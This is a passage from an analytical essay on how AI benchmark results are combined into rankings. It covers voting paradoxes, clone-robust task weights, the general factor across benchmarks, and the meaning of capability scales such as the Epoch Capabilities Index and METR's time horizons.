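Zhang and Hardt measured how strongly such changes can affect real benchmarks. They define a benchmark's diversity as how differently its tasks rank models. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some correct answers with random ones and searched for the mixture of noise that would change the ranking most. The more diverse the benchmark, the more its ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96 or 0.77, depending on how they measured the change.

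The Open LLM Leaderboard, with six very different tasks, was among the most sensitive. Carefully placed noise could move a model by 86% of the length of the ranking, or by 45% when at least half of the answers on every task had to stay correct.

For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, the study took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models to add. On more than half of these benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking of the top models. Across the eleven benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.61 or 0.50.

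Zhang and Hardt call both changes irrelevant because they don't affect how the original models compare on any task. This is right for the added models, but less clear for the noise. In a mean, making half of a task random has the same effect on the ranking as halving its weight. So for averaged benchmarks, they found that the ranking depends a lot on the weights when tasks disagree. This is still a problem for the view that an unweighted mean is neutral, because the gaps between models on a test depend on how many easy, hard and faulty questions it contains, and these gaps give the test an influence on the ranking that nobody chose.

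These are worst cases, and reasonable methods often agree. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared the mean with seven other ways of combining image-recognition results. The rankings from those seven had a Kendall correlation above 0.87 with the ranking by mean, so fewer than about 7% of pairs changed order.

These methods all used the same tasks, but changing the tasks can matter more than changing the method. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) took results for 55 models on the eight language tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark and averaged them over different selections of tasks. Six models could come first, depending on the selection, and the top three differed in nearly 60 of 70 selections.

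### Accuracy, speed and brevity

A benchmark may also have to combine several metrics on the same task. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, for 23 models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier. It treats metrics such as accuracy, speed and output length as the voters, rather than tasks. Each metric ranks the models on every subject.

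In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and wrote shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and wrote shorter answers, so majority voting across the three metrics produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every combination of three metrics from a list of six and counted a subject if any combination produced a cycle among any three models, so the result doesn't show that most comparisons are cyclic.

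Ranking models by their average position on the metrics avoids cycles but violates independence. Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models on each subject by accuracy, speed and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least one pair of the original models. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third until they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed without affecting GPT-3.5. Claude fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

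Arrow's theorem is about methods that must work for every possible set of rankings, but the rankings in a real benchmark may follow a pattern. One helpful pattern is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a single line so that each metric has one best model, and models do steadily worse on that metric the farther they are from it in either direction.

For the subject of human ageing, the models are arranged in the order GPT-4 Preview, GPT-4, GPT-3.5. Preview is the most accurate and GPT-3.5 the least. GPT-3.5 is the fastest and Preview the slowest. GPT-4 gives the shortest answers, followed by GPT-3.5 and then Preview. Each metric ranks a different model first, but none ranks GPT-4, the middle model in the arrangement, last. Majority voting across the three metrics ranks GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and Preview last.

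Majority preferences can't form a cycle. Among any three models in the order left, middle, right, no metric ranks the middle model last, so any metric that prefers left to middle must rank them left, middle, right. If a majority of metrics prefers left to middle, the same majority therefore prefers left to right, which rules out a cycle in which left beats middle, middle beats right and right beats left. The same reasoning from the other side rules out the opposite cycle. With an odd number of metrics and no ties, majority voting gives a complete ranking that satisfies Arrow's other three conditions. The ranking of A, B and C by task is also single-peaked, with B in the middle.

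Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics into 3,486 settings. The rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings (41%). This was true of 411 of the 415 settings that used only accuracy metrics, but these metrics are slightly different ways of marking the same answers, so there was little disagreement to resolve. It was true of 1,015 of the 3,071 settings whose metrics included speed or length.

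Majority voting can also work when rankings aren't single-peaked. Across all settings and subjects, it gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the figure was 80.84%.

Other benchmarks have less structure. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, Gordienko and colleagues compared seven methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the 80 datasets had single-peaked rankings. Majority voting still gave a consistent ranking on 40, and on another 21 one method beat each of the others by majority vote.

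These results show that real trade-offs are often orderly enough to produce a consistent ranking, but that ranking may not be neutral. In human ageing, Preview was right 85.7% of the time and GPT-4 83.4%. GPT-4 won because it was faster and its answers averaged 1.000 bytes, compared with Preview's 1.027. A difference of less than three hundredths of a byte therefore counted as much as the difference in accuracy. A hospital might prefer to give accuracy three votes, and Preview would then win by three votes to two. Single-peakedness guarantees a consistent ranking, and repeating a metric doesn't affect it, so the hospital's ranking would be just as consistent. We therefore can't use single-peakedness to decide how many votes each metric should have.

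### Duplicate tasks

Weights can also depend on how many tests someone wrote for each skill. Suppose we add a second translation test to the battery for A, B and C, and each gets the same mark as on the first. If every test counts equally, A's mean falls to 57.5 while B's stays at 60, so B takes the lead although we have learned nothing new about either system. Majority voting has the same weakness. Adding two coding tests to the original battery instead would give coding three votes out of five, and A would beat B.

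*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes weighting tasks so that similar ones share weight. The benchmark's designer places the tasks in a space where distance represents dissimilarity, and draws a ball of the same radius around each task. The designer then assigns the same amount of weight to every point inside at least one ball, and divides each point's weight equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's final weight is its share of the total.

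Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that these weights have several desirable properties in ordinary Euclidean space. Every task has some weight, near-copies have nearly equal weights, and a small change to a task changes its weight only slightly. Adding a near-copy of a task hardly affects the weights of distant tasks.

Suppose the tasks lie on a line, each ball has a radius of 1, and coding, medical advice and translation are far apart. If the two translation tests are in the same place, they share a third of the weight, and A leads 61.7 to 60, as it did before we added the second test. If they are one unit apart, their balls cover three units instead of two. Together they get three sevenths of the weight, and B leads 60 to 59.3. A and B tie when the two tests are two thirds of a unit apart, and B leads at greater distances.

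So whoever decides how similar the two translation tests are also decides whether A or B comes first. Berriaud and Wattenhofer say that the designer has to supply the measure of similarity, and point out that equal weights also assume something about similarity. If one test uses medical leaflets and the other contracts, a language teacher may consider them almost the same, while a clinic needs only the leaflets. Counting a red car and a blue car as options raised the same problem.

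We could try to measure the similarity of two tests from facts alone, either by comparing the content of their questions or by checking whether they rank systems in the same order. These methods can give different answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared them for 253 pairs of cybersecurity tasks and found a correlation of 0.516. In two of the tasks, from CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, models score software vulnerabilities, but the tasks' rankings of ten models had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29, and one model's position differed by five places. Judged by content, the tasks are near-duplicates and should share their weight, but their rankings differ enough that each would deserve almost the full weight of a separate task. With only ten models, the rankings are partly a matter of chance, so the true relation between the two measures may be closer. Still, both measures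 are value-free, and someone has to choose between them.

Clone-robust weights therefore move most of the value choice into the measure of similarity. They solve part of the problem, because once we fix the measure, a developer can do little to raise a system's rank by adding copies of a test it does well on. But a battery may deliberately include twenty coding tests because far more people want help with coding than with translation. If similar tests share their weight, the total no longer reflects that demand, and whether it should is a question about whose goals count.

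## The general factor in benchmark scores

AI systems that do well on coding tests tend to do well on tests of science and office work too. This is the strongest practical case for treating an overall score as neutral. If every test ranked systems in the same order, a hospital and a software firm could use the same overall score without agreeing on how much each test should count. Real tests agree a good deal, though not perfectly. The argument is therefore that someone still has to choose the weights, but the choice hardly affects the result.

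### How much the weights matter

Before combining tests, statisticians usually standardize the scores, so that each test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose two standardized tests, x and y, have a correlation of r. One evaluator weights them equally and uses the total x + y. Another thinks the second test is three times as important, and uses x + 3y. The variances of the two totals are 2 + 2r and 10 + 6r, and their covariance is 4 + 4r, so the correlation between them is

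(4 + 4r) / √((2 + 2r)(10 + 6r)) = 2√((1 + r)/(5 + 3r)).

If r is 0.7, the totals correlate at 0.98, and if r is 0.1, they correlate at 0.91. If scores are normally distributed, the evaluators would disagree about which of two randomly chosen systems is better 6.6% of the time when r is 0.7 and 13.5% of the time when r is 0.1.

These figures look good partly because both totals contain both tests. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, the totals would correlate at 0.89. But if a firm needs only coding and an agency needs only translation, the correlation between their rankings is just r. When r is 0.7, they disagree on about a quarter of all pairs.

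With more tests, the total depends less on how each test is weighted. If twelve tests all correlate with each other at 0.79, a total that gives half the weight to one test correlates at 0.98 with the equally weighted total. Someone who cares about only one of the twelve would get a ranking that correlates at 0.90 with the equally weighted one and orders about one pair of models in seven differently.

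### Components and factors

Principal component analysis first finds the weighted total of test scores with the largest variance across systems. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise doubling every weight would increase the variance. For two positively correlated tests, this total is (x + y)/√2, whose variance is 1 + r. The method then finds the total with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first. Here that is (x − y)/√2, which measures whether a system is better at the first test or the second and has a variance of 1 − r. The two variances add up to 2, the combined variance of the tests, so the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of it. This is 85% if r is 0.7 and 55% if r is 0.1.

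If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component's share of the variance is r + (1 − r)/k. For ten tests, a share of 75% therefore implies, roughly, an average correlation a little above 0.7. The share is always at least 1/k, so 50% is the minimum for two tests but would be high for forty.

Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about why the tests are correlated. In the simplest version, a system's score on test j is

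x_j = λ_j g + e_j,

where g is the system's level of a general factor, λ_j is the test's loading, or how strongly it depends on that factor, and e_j is everything particular to the test, including luck. If the particular parts are unrelated to each other and to g, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose coding and science correlate at 0.72, coding and translation at 0.63, and science and translation at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three correlations. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that comes from the factor, so here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%.

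This fit isn't evidence for the hypothesis, because we chose three loadings to match three correlations. A fourth test would add three correlations but only one loading, so the hypothesis could then fail. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis. They generate random data for the same number of systems and tests, and keep a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor does in 95% of the random datasets.

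Both methods derive their weights from the correlations alone, so the resulting index is value-free in Carter's sense. Whether it is neutral between ends depends on how well the general factor represents what different users need.

### How strong the factor is

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single factor, general intelligence, to explain this. In human data, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The figure is usually higher for AI models. Ilić and Gignac analysed results for 591 models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) and found a general factor that accounts for about 66% of the variance.

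Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Using parallel analysis, they retained a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Tests of coding and software tool use all had loadings above 0.8.

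A more recent sample gives a similar result. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores taken from Artificial Analysis in July 2026 for 96 model configurations that had results on the same twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some of the 96 are near-duplicates. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, the average rank correlation was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance.

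Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools. He held out each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven benchmarks. The predictions accounted for 77% of the variance, so a firm that wants office work done can learn a lot from an index that doesn't test office work. However, the eleven benchmarks always included the other three of these four, and academic tests alone might predict less well.

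Replacing the average with three factors raised the figure from 77% to 81%. The three factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the average misses some information that matters for many kinds of task. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three factors, but these methods were less accurate with either input.

The research organization Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. It gives the median as 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, though its description of the method reverses the two figures. The gap is small either way, so tests on different subjects agree about as well as tests on the same subject.

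In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half the variance. Its weights are all positive, and the largest are similar, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest level of the maths benchmark FrontierMath. The share may be lower partly because the data included unusual tests, such as operating a computer and understanding video, and lacked many scores, which Epoch AI estimated from similar models.

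The second component gives positive weights to tests of long tasks on a computer and negative weights to vision tests and very difficult maths. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, but it matches Anthropic's well-known emphasis on coding, which makes it more believable than the statistics alone would.

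Other studies find more than one factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components pass a parallel analysis. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. Zhu cites a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors under a more permissive rule.

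### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer found an even stronger first component, which explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. He also grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. His explanation is that developers first took the same approach, building larger models with more data, and then began to specialize, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

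The fall to 64% is only suggestive. Once the average is subtracted, the scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions. The first component must therefore account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests are unrelated, and by chance it will usually account for a good deal more. Parallel analysis can't be applied to so few models. A comparison on all five benchmarks is somewhat better evidence. There the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two of these periods, but each period has only seven models. In every sample large enough for parallel analysis, the second component was no larger than chance would explain.

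Krakauer also removed the general component from the five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, which he interprets as models gaining some abilities at the expense of others. However, much of this pattern is a mathematical result of removing the component. The component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. If five quantities with similar variances always add up to zero, their correlations must average about −0.25, and Krakauer found an average of −0.24. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition maths and graduate science still had a correlation of 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate science had a correlation of −0.80.

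### Deep and contingent explanations

A strong general factor doesn't explain why test scores are correlated. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who increases it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and a developer has to do unrelated work to improve each one. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

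A general factor can be contingent, as it is in household ownership. Richer households tend to own more wine and more books, so survey data on ownership would have a general factor, even though giving a family more books wouldn't increase the amount of wine it owns.

The difference matters most for neutrality on tasks nobody has tested. In the deep world, a model with a higher general score will probably do better on these too, so the score is useful for purposes the benchmark designers never considered. In the contingent world, the score reflects what developers have chosen to work on, which depends on what customers will pay for and which benchmarks get attention. The score would then tend to favour the biggest customers' purposes, as market prices do.

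Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic worked hard on coding agents, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on specialized training data for particular industries, which would be partly wasteful if improving one ability improved all the others. But this spending is also compatible with the deep world, since training on one industry's tasks may help with others.

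Comparing models of different sizes provides evidence for both explanations. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The general factor rose with model size in almost the same way regardless of the model's architecture or who had submitted it. If making a model larger improves many abilities at once, those abilities probably have something in common. But Hardy and colleagues also found that, as models grew, scores could rise on one benchmark and fall on another.

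To tell the two worlds apart, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that no developer has trained for, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on and so can't tell what is unusual for it. People also pay more attention to a new benchmark if the best models do badly on it, which would make the factor look weaker than it is.

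The study by Haznitrama and colleagues comes close to such a test. They adapted three psychological tests for AI models, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the three tests together correlated at 0.86. Both figures come from at most ten models, and some developers may have trained on the pictures, which came from a published dataset. Several models may also have failed the picture version because they couldn't see the pattern, rather than because they couldn't work it out.

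A controlled experiment would be more informative than another correlation. A developer could train copies of one model on different subjects and test every copy on all of them to see how far each kind of training carries over. If the general factor reflects a shared underlying ability, extra training in law would also improve the model's chemistry scores.

### Unequal models and close rivals

We can learn little about models that are close together from correlations across very unequal ones. Suppose we add nine weak systems to A, B and C from the earlier example. The first scores 0 on coding, medical advice and translation, the second scores 5 on all three, and so on up to 40. Across all twelve systems, the correlation between coding and translation is 0.88. Among A, B and C alone it is −0.66, because A is by far the best at coding and the worst at translation. Adding the weak systems produces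 a strong general factor, but A still ranks above B only if coding has enough weight.

The models in real samples differ widely in size and age. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard is largely a proxy for model size. His statistical model, which treats size as a cause of several narrower capabilities, predicted results on new benchmarks better than existing methods that predict performance from size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

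Release date has a similar effect on more recent models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true effect could be large or nonexistent. Removing the time trend from Krakauer's 19 models reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%.

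The factor gets weaker when we control for model size or release date, but most of it remains, so contrary to the objection, it isn't only a difference between old and new models. Removing the time trend also removes real progress, because later models have abilities that earlier ones lack, along with everything else that changes over time.

Even after adjusting for the date, the models differ in quality, and a buyer usually chooses among the few best. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a science test. Most of the scores came from the developers themselves. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.72, about what Epoch AI found in general. Yet the five best models at coding were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench and as much as 9.1 points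 apart on GPQA, so the coding scores were nearly useless for choosing among those five for science.

Developers also differed in emphasis. Amin fitted a line that predicts a model's GPQA score from its SWE-bench score. On average, Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on GPQA than the line predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13 points below the line, but Claude Opus 4.6 was 3 points above it, so a developer's emphasis isn't a reliable guide to any one model. A single model's position can also vary, as when GPT-5.4 rose 7.8 points relative to the line with more computation for each answer.

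### Which models and which tests

The factor also depends on who takes the tests. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark, and do little better than guessing on GPQA. Many AI models do the opposite, so no single index can rank people and models correctly on both. A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index to human test-takers therefore uses four skills instead of one: solving abstract puzzles, knowing science, carrying out long tasks, and answering questions from older, mostly easy benchmarks. It predicts held-out scores much better than a single index. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs of the analysis produce the same four skills only under the assumptions that experts are at least as good as non-experts and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones.

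The human results show that a general factor describes a particular group of test-takers. Someone choosing between AI systems doesn't need an index that also ranks people, but a new kind of AI system could have an unusual profile too. The group of AI systems tested may also contain fewer independent cases than it seems to. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies or combinations of a few base models, which makes the statistics look more precise than they are and biases the factor towards the largest families.

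The general factor depends on which tests are included. Suppose a battery contains one coding test and one translation test, with a correlation of 0.5. The first principal component gives them equal weight. If we add a second coding test that correlates at 0.9 with the first and at 0.5 with translation, the weights become 0.62 for each coding test and 0.48 for translation. Coding now gets 72% of the total weight, more than the two thirds it would get if each test counted equally. Principal component analysis therefore increases the influence of similar tests, so it doesn't correct for a battery with many versions of the same skill, as clone-robust weights would.

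A test's variance doesn't measure its importance. If every system gets full marks on a test of reading prescriptions, the test has no variance and no effect on the general factor, even though a hospital couldn't use a system that failed it. Once some systems begin to fail, the test starts to affect the ranking, although it is no more important to the hospital than before.

### When the weights can be ignored

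A strong general factor makes the choice of weights unimportant when comparing systems that are far apart. Suppose the factor accounts for 75% of the variance on each of ten tests, and the rest is normally distributed and independent from test to test. If one system is two standard deviations above another on the factor, the lower one has a less than 1% chance of scoring higher on any given test. The higher one has a 93% chance of beating it on all ten, so we can rank most such pairs without relying on the factor.

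If the two systems are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the lower one has a 40% chance of doing better on any particular test, and the higher one has less than a 1% chance of winning all ten. The factor is just as strong as before, but the ranking now depends on which tests the user cares about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch AI's index, assumes that a single number describes each model's capabilities, but also states that a model ahead in one domain, such as coding, could be behind in another.

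We can therefore treat an overall score as nearly neutral when comparing a much better system with a much worse one, as long as the user's goals depend on the kinds of task in the benchmarks. For systems as close as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, the user still has to choose how much weight to give each kind of task.

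## Index points, human hours and money as units of capability

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Opus 5.5 by one point on the Intelligence Index. A buyer who accepts that ranking still doesn't know how much better Gemini is, and if the difference is tiny, she should probably take the cheaper model. Measuring the difference requires a unit as well as a ranking. People now measure AI capability in index points, hours of human work and money.

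### What a scale allows us to say

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far we can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so any change that preserves the order loses nothing. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, and we can choose only the zero and the size of the unit. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C are 50, 68 and 86 °F, and the two steps are equal on both scales. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 isn't twice 50, so we can't use either scale to say that one day was twice as hot as another. A ratio scale has a true zero, so we can choose only the unit. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether we measure them in metres or feet.

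Different claims about AI need different scales. "A is more capable than B" needs only an ordinal scale. "Progress is speeding up" compares the sizes of gains, so it needs an interval scale, and "twice as capable" needs a ratio scale. Suppose the best systems of three successive years score 10, 20 and 35. The gains are 10 and 15, so progress seems to be speeding up. If we take the natural logarithm of each score, the gains are 0.69 and 0.56, and progress seems to be slowing down. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the systems, so if the scores are only ordinal, neither description is correct.

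### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combined 41 benchmarks in the mid-2026 version of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index applies the standard model from psychological testing to whole benchmarks:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b and α_b are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b, and σ is again the logistic curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

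Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI have a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Ten points roughly double the odds of success on WeirdML and multiply them by about eight on ARC-AGI, so the improvement an index point represents depends on the benchmark.

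Nobody can observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so Epoch AI estimates them together using a Bayesian method. It starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more probability to those that make the observed scores likely. It includes an AI model only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%, and it doesn't use information about the model's developer, release date or training computation. It reports the average estimate of each model's capability with a 90% interval.

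Benchmark scores can't determine the zero or the unit of such a scale. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 7 to every capability and difficulty, because the differences don't change, or if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Epoch AI sets the zero and unit by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is one twentieth of the gap between these two models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a different zero and unit, and put GPT-5 at 2.65 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and 1.97. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude's on the current scale and 35% or 46% higher on the old one, so the percentage depends on the choice of zero and doesn't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is.

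Epoch AI agrees that a single ECI value has no meaning by itself. But it says the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things we care about may not be linear in ECI points.

If only the order of ECI scores has meaning, they can't support important claims about how much AI progress has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recently investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence includes Anthropic's progress in ECI points.

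### Whether the intervals are real

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that the intervals come from the assumed curve. Take three models that score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. The logistic curve puts them at about −1, 0 and 2, so the second gap is twice the first. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the gaps would be 23 and 38, making the second only about 1.7 times the first. We can't tell from the data which curve to use. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two versions explained almost the same share of the variation in scores, 86.4% and 86.8%.

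Lewis accepts that switching between ordinary curves would make little difference to the overall picture. He is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Under that assumption, a rise from 50% to 73% on any benchmark represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all behave like this. If each benchmark can have its own shape, we can stretch or compress any part of the capability scale and change the curves to compensate, so the scores determine only the order of the models.

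Even a shared shape doesn't determine the intervals. Define a new capability C′ = e^(C/20) and a new difficulty D′ = e^(D/20). Epoch AI's formula becomes

performance = 1 / (1 + (D′/C′)^(20α)),

which makes exactly the same predictions and is about as simple. Performance now depends on the ratio of capability to difficulty instead of the difference. A steady rise in C is an exponential rise in C′, so a model's last 20 points count for more than all the points before them. A commenter on Lewis's post makes this point in defence of the existing measures: steady progress in ECI and exponential progress on another scale can be the same progress in different units. That removes the apparent conflict between the two graphs, but it also means that we can't find out from either graph whether capability is "really" growing steadily or exponentially.

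Lewis's other objection is that people design new benchmarks around current models. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, can't be used to compare them, so designers look for tasks that separate current models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 of the old units a year. Lewis points out that developers began releasing reasoning models around then, and that new benchmarks concentrated on maths, coding and multi-step problems, which suit such models. In his analysis, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from a change in the tests.

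He calls this evidence far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may really separate models better, in which case the index handles them correctly. The old ones may look shallow because most models in the data score near the maximum on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also repeated its analysis with 100 random selections of benchmarks, and in 95% of them the rate of progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This suggests the trend doesn't depend on any single benchmark, but random selection can't remove a bias that most recent benchmarks share.

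A commenter asked Lewis what test would change his mind, and suggested refitting the index with other curves or scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis expects the acceleration to survive both tests, perhaps in a weaker form, but wouldn't take that as proof that the acceleration is real. He is right about the curves, since the transformation above leaves every prediction unchanged. But if the acceleration survived on older benchmarks, his explanation would be much less convincing, because nobody could have designed those benchmarks around models that didn't yet exist.

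Another commenter replied that temperature has the same problem. We could decide that the step from 10 to 100 kelvins equals the step from 100 to 1,000, and engineers use whichever measurement best predicts the result they need. Lewis also finds some hope in the history of thermometers. But mercury and alcohol thermometers nearly agreed, and anyone could check them against freezing and boiling water. Measures of AI have few such fixed points, and some rise linearly while others rise exponentially. A third commenter said that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him.

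Unlike the choice of units, Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks can change the order of the models as well as the gaps between them. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used", and notes that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions a plan to let users pick their own benchmarks, which could change more than the units of the results.

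### Hours of human work

Hours seem to avoid these difficulties. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that benchmark designers can stretch part of a scale by adding many tasks of similar difficulty, but it is less critical of "natural" metrics, which estimate real-world quantities. One of its examples is METR's time horizon. Time has a true zero, and two hours is twice as long as one hour regardless of who measures it.

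METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

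P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

The choice of 50% can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent P has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success on a task of t hours are 4/t. On a one-hour task the odds are 4 to 1, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Its 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes. Agent Q has a 50% horizon of three hours and odds of (3/t)², so its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Its 80% horizon is an hour and a half, and its 99% horizon is about 18 minutes. P ranks higher at 50%,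 but Q ranks higher at 80% and 99%.

The threshold a user needs depends on how much she loses when a task fails. If she gains v from a success and loses c from a failure, delegating a task is worthwhile when the chance of success is above c/(c + v). The threshold is 50% when the loss equals the gain, 80% when it is four times the gain, and 99% when it is 99 times the gain. A programmer who can discard a bad attempt in a minute may accept a threshold below 50%, whereas a hospital may need one far above 99%. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons, which show similar trends. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on a few broken ones.

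The curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Lewis reports that if we edit Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeds at every short task it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% earlier. Its 80% horizon rises. On any reasonable definition, an agent that gets better at short tasks and no worse at long ones should not count as less capable.

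### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

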